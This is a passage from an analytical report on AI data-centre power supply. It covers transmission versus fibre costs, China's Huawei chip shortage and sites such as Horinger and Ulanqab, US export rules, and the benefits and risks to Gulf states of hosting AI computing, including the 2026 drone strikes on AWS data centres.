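| Output with the two largest reactors off | 5.9 GW | 4.5 GW | 5.6 million |
| A quarter of that output | 1.5 GW | 1.1 GW | 1.4 million |
| Output lost to full lines | 37 MW | 29 MW | 35,000 |

With the Amazon chips used at New Carlisle, 4.5 GW of IT power would support 3.6 million H100e instead of 5.6 million. Cooling efficiency matters less, changing the result by about 8% in either direction.

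Two more 1,340 MW reactors are under construction at Hanul. The project was 29.8% complete at the end of April 2026. The second reactor should be ready in 2033, which is a long wait for a developer that measures delays in months.

The same calculation for Three Gorges gives about 6.5 million H100e, using the dam's average output in the first quarter of 2025 and again ignoring existing customers. The dam has 2.6 times Hanul's nameplate capacity but could support only about 16% more chips year-round. Even that may be too high, because output in the driest weeks can fall below the quarterly average.

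### Moving electricity or moving data

The chips can be far from the power station because high-voltage lines carry electricity over long distances with modest losses. The highest-capacity lines could supply any AI site now planned. Epoch AI estimates that a US 765-kilovolt corridor with two circuits can carry 6–7 GW over long distances. China, India and the European Union have direct-current lines, some of which carry over 10 GW. Direct-current lines need converter stations at each end because ordinary grids use alternating current.

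One transmission line carries power about 1,600 km from Qinghai, Talatan's province, to Henan in central China. It cost $3.18 billion and has 8 GW converter stations, according to *中国建成国内最大的太阳能发电站* (2020), an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons on a solar project in Qinghai. The fibre figures below come from Epoch AI's design for a training network powered by 23 gas plants, and assume US construction costs.

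| | Direct-current power line | Fibre for a training network |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 8 GW | 6 million gigabits per second each way |
| Cost per kilometre | about $2 million | about $60,000 |
| Cost of 1,600 km | $3.2 billion | about $100 million, with switches |
| Losses over 1,600 km | about 6% of the power | very little power |

The fibre is about 30 times cheaper. The gap would probably be wider if both figures came from the same country, since construction generally costs less in China. The fibre figure is also for a very demanding use, connecting distant sites that work on one pretraining run. A site that trains a model by itself can use much cheaper links.

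Even so, the power line costs little compared with the data centre. An 8 GW site would cost about $240 billion, and the Qinghai line would add just over 1% to that. Losing 6% of the electricity in transmission would add only about 0.4% to the site's yearly cost, because electricity is a small part of that cost.

The time it takes to build a line matters more. Bye says a US transmission line typically takes around ten years, and one between Kansas and Indiana stalled for over a decade because some of its 1,700 landowners held out. In South Korea, a line between North Dangjin and Shin Tangjeong was planned for 2012 but opened in December 2024, 21 years after the project began, according to S&P Global. The 280 km of new lines between the Hanul area and Seoul also face local opposition, and power plants on the east coast have stood idle while the lines are delayed, according to Asia Business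 Daily's *Donghaean-Metropolitan Transmission Line "Terminus"*. Those idle plants may be able to offer a data centre far more power than Hanul's reactors can.

Fibre needs permits too, and Epoch AI expects them to be complicated where a route crosses state borders. But developers can bury the cables out of sight along existing highways. Where a new power line would take a decade, it is usually faster to build the data centre near the power station and run fibre to it.

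Moving the power makes more sense when a line with spare capacity already exists, or when a company has already installed its chips somewhere else. It also makes sense when a site needs more power than any single nearby station can provide, because a strong grid can combine the output of several stations and make up for one that fails. In China, a new line may also be a realistic option, since State Grid, the country's main grid company, built the Qinghai line in about two years.

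The advantage of owning a large power station therefore depends on the grid around it. If the transmission lines are weak, some of the power can't reach other customers, so a data centre next door can use it. If the lines are strong, a data centre hundreds of kilometres away can buy the same power, and the owner's location is worth much less.

### Oak Ridge, Hanford and aluminium smelters

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, put its two main production sites near large sources of power. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium with electricity from the dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal company. The reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, using water from the Columbia River for cooling and power from the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams. Both places also had few inhabitants, which helped with safety and secrecy.

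The federal government owned those dams, so in wartime it could put the bomb plants ahead of other customers. A state that controls a dam or nuclear station would have the same advantage today. But the project also built a coal-fired station of about 240 MW at Oak Ridge, partly so that a grid fault wouldn't interrupt enrichment.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker as an argument for putting everything in one place. Oak Ridge and Hanford were about 3,000 km apart and did separate jobs, and each had to send only small amounts of material to the laboratory at Los Alamos, but the chips in a pretraining run have to exchange results every few seconds. Oak Ridge also used only a few hundred megawatts, far less than Colossus 2.

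Aluminium smelters are closer in size to AI sites, and a single one can use more than a gigawatt. Smelting uses a very large, constant electric current to separate the metal from its ore. Epoch AI puts the Maaden smelter in Saudi Arabia at 1.2 GW and the one in Bahrain at 1.6 GW, about the same as the facility power of Colossus 2. Smelter companies often own their power stations. Emirates Global Aluminium has a 2,620 MW gas-fired station at Al Taweelah in Abu Dhabi, according to Power Technology, and Aluminium Bahrain has been adding 681 MW to its own supply, according to S&P Global.

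But smelter companies choose locations for different reasons than AI developers do. Electricity makes up roughly a third of the cost of aluminium, so a smelter company will build far away to get cheap power and is able to wait for it. An AI developer cares more about getting power soon than about its price.

Power cuts can also ruin a smelter's equipment, because the metal starts to solidify within hours. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, so it could accept a less reliable supply, although the idle chips would still cost it a lot.

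## Does abundant electricity make up for China's shortage of AI chips?

For now, China's extra electricity makes up for very little of its AI chip shortage. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States but has far fewer AI chips. Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer, will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity in 2026 as Nvidia. Running all of Huawei's output from that year would take about 3 GW, less than 0.3% of what China generates.

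### The case for electricity

Some of the best-known arguments for China's advantage come from the United States. OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its lead in AI while an "electron gap" with China persists. Elon Musk has called electricity the main constraint on AI and predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told Congress in 2025 that America needed energy "in all forms".

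*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of the world's electricity. That year it added more than three times France's total generating capacity, and it aims to add another 1,500 GW by 2030.

The strongest argument that abundant electricity makes up for China's chip shortage is that a developer with weak chips can link more of them together and pay for the extra power. China can do this now, and its chips will improve, while the United States may need years to build power lines and get grid equipment.

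Chinese state media put more emphasis on the grid. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, Li (2026) argues that a country's scarcest input limits its progress in AI, and that for the US this input is electricity. China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines by July 2026, and its regions can exchange more than 380 GW. Li also cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that US grid operators will serve only 28% of the 1,000 GW or more that data centre developers have requested.

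That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 28% of 1,000 GW is still 280 GW. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total capacity of US data centres at 56 GW at the end of 2026, so the grid could turn away most requests and still supply five times that capacity.

### Why chips run out first

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia this year. The full study, by Epoch AI, projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100 equivalents, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million with a combined capacity of 23 million.

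Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Half of that year's chips will use slower memory, making them less suitable for some AI work.

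With Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, Huawei might produce the equivalent of around 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply. Huawei's output would still be 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's sales decisions also point to a shortage. The company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

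Data centre capacity also suggests that a lack of powered buildings doesn't explain why China trails the US in AI computing. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 GW of data centre capacity in China, about 43% of the US figure. But going by the Epoch AI shares given earlier, China has added only about a seventh as much AI computing capacity as the US since 2022. China's total is uncertain, since published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

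Besides Huawei, other Chinese companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba design their own chips, and smugglers bring in some foreign ones. Since January 2026 the US government has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, as described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 is far better for training than any other chip available in China. It does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so a million of them would add more capacity than everything Huawei makes this year. Approving H200 sales could therefore ease China's shortage much faster than building power stations could.

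### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in the northern region of Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's size from satellite images.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat they could remove, and converted that into IT power. They left out the north zone because it has too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW.

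Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured "ghosts" around several fans show that the blades moved while the satellite was taking the picture. Three of the four buildings appear to be operating, and Cottier and Bye expect the fourth to start by December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates operating IT power at only 170 MW. This figure excludes the fourth building and allows for empty racks, since about 76% of racks in the area are reportedly in use.

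Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

When the study came out, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing capacity. With Epoch AI's newer estimate for Colossus 2, the ratio is about 18. That 18-fold gap exists because Colossus 2 has 7.3 times as much IT power and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt.

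More electricity could in principle remove the first difference, but Huawei would also need enough chips to use it. Horinger already had about 11% of the total stock of 910Cs by August. Huawei had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March, which together would have less than half the capacity of Colossus 2.

The site's planned growth won't soon change this. Epoch AI projects that it will have 351 MW of power and computing capacity equivalent to 141,000 H100s in early 2028. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings, but only one new building was under construction in August.

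### How much power replaces a better chip

The table shows each site's IT power per H100e of capacity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another large site in Inner Mongolia, which TikTok's owner, ByteDance, may be using.

| Site | Status | IT power | H100e | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | Operating | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | 0.84 kW |
| Abilene, United States | Operating | 824 MW | 1.02 million | 0.81 kW |
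| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | Operating | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 kW |
| Horinger, China | Operating | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| Horinger, next building | Under construction, due 2028 | 135 MW | 37,000 | 3.6 kW |

The operating Chinese sites need two to two and a half times as much power for the same computation. An older comparison of complete systems gives a similar result. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has about five times as many chips as an Nvidia rack, each a third as fast as Nvidia's, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Overall, it is about 1.7 times as fast. It uses four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, so it needs about 2.4 times as much energy per operation.

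China can easily afford the extra electricity its chips use. Electricity costs about 4.8 US cents per kilowatt-hour in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab, compared with the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI assumed for a US site. Even if the same computation took 2.5 times as much electricity in Ulanqab, the electricity bill would be only about 40% higher. Electricity makes up around 7% of a US site's yearly cost, so a 40% increase wouldn't stop anyone from training a model.

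Getting enough chips is much harder. Consider the 100-day training run from the start of the report, which used 930,000 H100e and 1 GW of facility power:

930,000 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.2 million Ascend 910C chips

930,000 × 2.1 kW ≈ 2.0 GW of IT power

2.0 × 1.3 ≈ 2.5 GW of facility power

China could supply 2.5 GW from any of several large power bases. But 1.2 million chips is more than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March, and about 80% of the chips of all types it will make in 2026.

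The same method shows where extra power stops helping. The newer chips planned for Horinger need about 1.8 kW of IT power each, including their share of the surrounding equipment:

1.5 million × 1.8 kW ≈ 2.7 GW of IT power

2.7 × 1.3 ≈ 3.5 GW of facility power

Huawei's 2026 chips would need 2.9 GW at 1.5 kW per chip, the lower figure, from Horinger today. Once China has about 3 GW of new data centre power for these chips, another gigawatt would have no chips to run. China generated an average of about 1,210 GW in 2025.

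Matching Nvidia's 2026 output with Huawei chips would take about 63 GW, or 5% of China's generation. That would be a lot of new demand, but a plausible amount for a country that plans to add 300 GW of capacity a year. Making the chips would be out of reach, however, because Huawei would have to produce 26 times as many.

Electricity may matter more if Chinese chip production grows rapidly. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. At Horinger's present efficiency, a year's output at that rate would need 33–49 GW of new facility power. A country that could connect that much every year would have a real advantage.

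The efficiency gap may also widen before then. Huawei's new Ascend 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of an H100, which is why the next Horinger building performs so poorly in the table. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation.

Huawei's 950DT has less than a sixth of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300, but half its memory bandwidth. Generating text often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, so Huawei's chips may compare better with Nvidia's at inference and at generating reinforcement learning rollouts than at pretraining.

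Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers have since made more use of domestic hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim, among others.

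### Moving computing to the wind and sun

In early 2022 China's government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme that steers data centres from the crowded east coast towards western and northern regions with more land and energy. The largest clusters are now in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, according to *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026).

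In June 2026 the government published an energy plan for 2026–2030 that goes further. Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, notes that the previous plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build efficiently, while the new one treats computing as electricity demand that officials should plan together with the power supply. The new plan also introduces "green direct connection", which links a data centre straight to a wind or solar plant.

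One such project is in Ulanqab, where the data centre company Centrin Data built 300 MW of wind and solar power with 45 MW of storage and a 16-kilometre line to its site, according to Zhang (2026) in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*. The company expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours a year from these plants, an average of 97 MW. The site also draws on the public grid.

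Long power lines also let developers build data centers far from large power sources. Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, runs a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in the city of Zhengzhou, a long way from the northern wind bases. Li argues that the national grid makes this possible. If so, China's advantage comes more from its whole electricity system than from any one dam or wind base.

### Ulanqab: what exists and what companies have promised

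Ulanqab, a city about 350 km from Beijing, has cheap power and an average temperature of about 4°C, which makes cooling easier. Alibaba, Huawei and Apple all have data centres there. An Alibaba Cloud executive said in Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) that training was moving west for cheap energy while inference moved east to be near users.

Companies have reportedly committed to 12.5 GW of data centre capacity in Ulanqab, but actual electricity use is much lower. The city's data centres used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global, or about 0.9 GW on average. At the usual 60–80% utilisation, that implies 1.2–1.5 GW of operating facility power, including data centres that do no AI work. Colossus 2 alone needs more than that at its peak, about 1.7 GW.

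| | Status | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres in the city | Operating, average use in early 2026 | 0.9 GW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Operating IT power | 0.22 GW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, late 2027 | Projected IT power | 0.7 GW |
| DeepSeek | Reported plan | 1 GW |
| Envision Galaxy Campus | Planned total, partly open | 2 GW |
| All projects | Reported commitments | 12.5 GW |

Envision, a Chinese wind turbine and battery company, opened its Galaxy Campus in August 2026. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a building designed for up to a million AI chips and a million petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second). Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) puts the planned total capacity at 2 GW.

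The campus can't have been close to full. Officials said in late October that the whole city had 190,000 petaflops, less than a fifth of what Envision designed its campus to hold. If they counted 16-bit operations, that is about 190,000 H100e, or an eighth of Colossus 2. A million chips would also be two-thirds of the AI chips Huawei makes this year.

Bloomberg reported in July 2026, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek intends to add 1 GW of capacity in Ulanqab, partly in its own buildings and partly in rented ones. Some of it would be running by the end of 2027 or early 2028 (summarised in Xiao, 2026, *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力*). The project would be much larger than any site a Chinese company now operates. DeepSeek hasn't announced it, though one of the company's job advertisements mentions a gigawatt-scale campus.

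Huawei could take more than a year to make enough AI chips to use one gigawatt of IT power. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At 1.8 kW each, 160,000 chips would need less than 0.3 GW and provide as much computing power as about 80,000 Nvidia H100s. Using a full gigawatt would take about 560,000 of these chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 this year.

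Construction is less of an obstacle. The high-tech zone had 22 computing projects under way in October, with nearly 30,000 workers. Caixin Global reports that a Chinese data centre typically takes 6–12 months to build, compared with 12–24 months in the United States. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation.

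### Can data centres use up China's surplus power?

Ma suggests that Beijing also wants data centres to create domestic demand for surplus renewable electricity and solar panels. Inner Mongolia and other regions with the most computing projects waste the most wind and solar power, because their grids can't use or export all of it. China also makes more solar panels than it needs, and its growing exports have caused resentment abroad.

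Data centers could absorb some of the surplus, but probably not most of it. Li cites official projections that computing will use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 170 billion in 2025. The government wants about two-thirds of the 1,500 GW of new capacity to be renewable. If those 1,000 GW averaged 15% of their maximum output, they would generate about 1,300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about twice the increase in demand from computing. At the higher output that officials expect around Ulanqab, they would generate nearly five times the increase.

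Local supply could still fall short where many data centres cluster. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports a Ulanqab official's estimate that about 10 GW of potential wind and solar capacity around the city's new industrial park could produce more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of 3.4 GW, while 12.5 GW of data centres would use 7.5–10 GW on average.

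The chip shortage limits this plan too. If AI chips as efficient as Horinger's used all the extra electricity in the 2030 projection, China would need another 38 million H100e, more than 40 times Huawei's 2026 output. Ordinary servers and imported chips will use some of that electricity, but the projection still looks high unless chip production grows very quickly.

Chinese spending on AI infrastructure has also been low. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest US companies outspent the four largest Chinese ones by about eight to one. This may be partly because Chinese companies also use state-backed data centres, which don't appear in their own spending. Ma expects Chinese investment to rise as the new energy plan takes effect.

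### Using Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese developers have also been able to get around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and using them over the internet. These chips never enter China and don't use Chinese electricity.

US rules used to focus on who received the chips. In May 2026, BIS, the US agency that administers export controls, told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company operates elsewhere (BIS, 2026). A foreign data centre owner with no Chinese parent could still buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

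A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets that gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect on Chinese models. The best indication so far comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They said Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad. Moonshot could move the work to China, where there is plenty of power, but it would then have to compete with DeepSeek, ByteDance and others for Huawei's chips.

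## What do the Gulf states and other energy-rich hosts gain?

A country with plenty of power and no chips of its own can invite foreign companies to bring theirs. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are trying this on the largest scale. So far they have gained access to American chips and AI services, but no visible influence over how anyone trains a leading model. The biggest Gulf site was only starting to test its first buildings in December 2026, and Iranian drones had already put other data centres in the region out of service for more than six months.

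### What exists and what companies have announced

In May 2025 the US and UAE presidents unveiled a plan for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 GW. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report.

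The first phase, Stargate UAE, has a budget of $30 billion. G42's data centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and is starting to test the equipment before use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. If the 200 MW is IT power and the chips are as efficient as those at Abilene, the buildings could hold about 250,000 H100e, a sixth of what Colossus 2 has.

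| Project | Status in December 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, first two buildings | Built, commissioning under way | 200 MW |
| Abu Dhabi campus, first phase | Partly built | 1 GW |
| Abu Dhabi campus, in full | Planned | 5 GW |
| Khazna's site in Ajman, UAE | Close to handover | 100 MW |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia, Saudi Arabia | Planned, to start in late 2026 | up to 84 MW |
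| All of Humain's sites, Saudi Arabia | Planned | over 6 GW |

The Ajman figure comes from Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

It isn't clear whether the 5 GW measures the complex's total power needs or only its computing capacity. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes it as the power the complex needs, which would support around 4.8 million H100e. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) describes it as computing capacity, which would mean about 6.2 million H100e. Either way, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Few countries have that much spare power all year, so the UAE would probably have to build new power stations.

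Saudi Arabia's programme is at an earlier stage. Its main company, Humain, belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund. The 84 MW expansion would add about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Of that capacity, 50 MW is for a US customer that Humain hasn't named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The cloud company Nebius has become the first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom, on the Red Sea coast, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

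In November, Humain signed two loans with a Saudi state fund, worth up to $667 million in total. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), $293 million is for chips that would use about 25 MW, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. Nexithon sees this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips, and that whoever controls the connections will set the terms.

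The costs make that look doubtful. By Epoch AI's estimates, the grid loan covers about 1% of the $38 billion that Humain would need to use that connection fully. Servers and networking for even 25 MW would cost about $650 million, more than twice the chip loan. Humain is still sensible to start on the connection early, because a late one could delay the whole site. But it can't set terms for anyone until it has the chips, which requires the US government's approval.

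### What the United States asks for in return

American companies need a licence to send advanced chips to the Gulf. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If each chip needs about 2.7 kW, as the slightly older GB200 does, each company's full allowance of chips would use roughly 95 MW of facility power. That is about half the power capacity of the first two Abu Dhabi buildings.

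The Trump administration has since improved the UAE's access to chips, which now matches that of European countries, according to The Wall Street Journal. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American technology.

The November 2026 US rule on remote access also makes it harder for the Gulf states to rent chips to Chinese developers, who would probably be eager to rent them. The Gulf states can't easily buy from a Chinese supplier either, since Huawei has delayed selling its AI chips abroad.

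The Gulf states have more bargaining power as investors. Gulf funds have reportedly discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A large stake might give a fund some influence over a developer, even if the fund's country hosted no chips.

### What the hosts can do with the computing

*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. Under one, officials use OpenAI's models to check permit applications against government rules, starting with food imports. The models run on chips inside the UAE. Another agreement covers investment analysis for Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. A G42 subsidiary also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government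 bodies, businesses and schools.

All of these uses are inference. Running the models locally may keep sensitive data in the country, and the agreements give the UAE a more dependable supply of AI services than ordinary customers get. But OpenAI still decides how to train the models and when to replace them.

The Gulf states also hope to export computing. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). In Saudi Arabia, DataVolt is building a $1 billion data centre at Neom to sell computing abroad (Martin, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, 2026).

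### Four kinds of control

How much a host earns, and how much influence it has over its tenants, depends on which parts of the site it controls. The table breaks down the yearly cost of a typical US site with 1 GW of IT power, using the Epoch AI estimates given earlier. Gulf prices will differ.

| Control over | Who has it in Abu Dhabi | Yearly cost per GW | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
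| Land and power | The Emirati state | $0.6 billion | Cut off electricity, raise its price, refuse an expansion |
| The building | G42 and Khazna | about $1.7 billion, with other running costs | Decide who enters and who maintains the equipment |
| The chips | Their owner, within the terms of the US licence | $6.2 billion | Decide who uses the computing |
| The model | The developer | not included | Change it, copy it or withdraw it |

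A host that supplies only the power, land and building would receive about $2.3 billion a year per gigawatt before its own costs, roughly 27% of the total. Most of the money goes to whoever owns the chips. G42 and Humain can buy chips under their own licences, so they may earn much of it. The split at Stargate UAE is harder to predict. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that American companies would operate the campus's data centres, but an operator doesn't have to own the chips.

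Few energy-rich countries could afford to do the same. Paraguay's unused share of the Itaipu dam averages about 1.4 GW, and selling all of it at US prices would bring in about $1 billion a year. A data centre using that much power would cost about $42 billion, close to Paraguay's annual GDP. Paraguay could rent out power and land, but foreigners would have to pay for nearly everything else. The Gulf states' advantage over other hosts therefore comes at least as much from their savings as from their energy.

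Kazakhstan shows how a country can use its control over electricity against the computing businesses it hosts. Bitcoin miners, who run many specialised computers to earn digital currency, moved there in 2021 for the cheap power, many of them from China, which had banned mining. In January 2022 the country ran short of electricity, and the state grid operator, KEGOC, cut off the miners, leaving them with machines they owned but couldn't run.

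A Gulf government could do the same to an AI developer. Each month without power would cost the owner of 1 GW of chips about $500 million, while the host would give up less than $200 million in payments. The developer would lose time as well as money. But the government wouldn't get the model, and the developer could carry on elsewhere if it had a recent copy and enough spare chips.

The threat would also be hard to use twice. On Epoch AI's figures, chips pay for themselves over roughly four to five years, after which a site needs new ones to keep up. The US could refuse to license the replacements, and other developers would hesitate to move in. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that hosts could use this kind of leverage in a diplomatic dispute, but cites no case of a host doing so with an AI site.

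The tenant has more bargaining power than the host before the chips arrive. Emirati and US officials boasted that OpenAI would be the campus's first tenant and would eventually take 20% of its capacity. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026, although OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress on infrastructure with the UAE. By then G42 had been building for more than a year, and OpenAI was still free to withdraw.

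### Should American developers build abroad?

The US government's case for the Gulf agreements is partly about alliances. The US Department of Commerce presents the campus as part of a technology partnership between the US and UAE governments, with investment in both countries. Supporters can also argue that without the agreements, the UAE might have kept its AI ties with China.

Brookings lists plentiful energy, quick permits, subsidies and well-funded Gulf investors as reasons for developers to build in these countries. In the United States, by contrast, some counties have stopped approving new data centres, and several state legislatures are considering bans.

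The gain in speed looks small, though. The Carnegie study described earlier put the UAE only two months ahead of the United States. Using 1 GW of IT power two months earlier is worth about $1 billion in hardware costs. The lead could grow if American opposition spreads.

Brookings weighs this against the risk that spies or insiders could steal a model's parameters, tamper with the hardware or secretly watch what a site does. The host's laws might also force a company to hand over data or change how it operates. Control over the building matters more here than control over the power, because guards and maintenance staff can get close to the machines. For a country without a leading developer, a stolen model could be worth far more than rent. But if anyone discovered the theft, the country could lose its supply of chips.

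Seizing the chips would be less useful, because the government would need people who could run them and spare parts from the companies it had taken them from. Thieves might have more success with small numbers of chips. Brookings notes that chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle.

Brookings also compares the Gulf with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If American developers came to depend on a few foreign sites, the United States might have to promise to defend those sites. A Gulf government could see that promise as one of the main benefits of hosting. In 2026, however, American data centres also drew attacks.

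The Brookings paper is the start of a nine-month project and doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers are. Only the danger of attack has direct evidence.

### The attacks of March 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran at the end of February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged two data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said the drone strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

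More than six months later, AWS had still not restored the data centers. On 15 September it said it couldn't recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for finishing.

These were general cloud sites, and most customers recovered by moving to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. An AI developer could recover a model the same way, but it would also need somewhere else to run it, and several hundred thousand free AI chips are much harder to find than spare room for a few servers.

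On speed alone, a two-month head start would not be worth a one-in-three chance of a six-month outage. About a 4% chance of an attack that destroyed all the servers in a 1 GW site would be enough to cancel the $1 billion gain. Drones would be unlikely to destroy everything, and a developer might have other reasons to build in the Gulf, but the gain leaves little room for risk.

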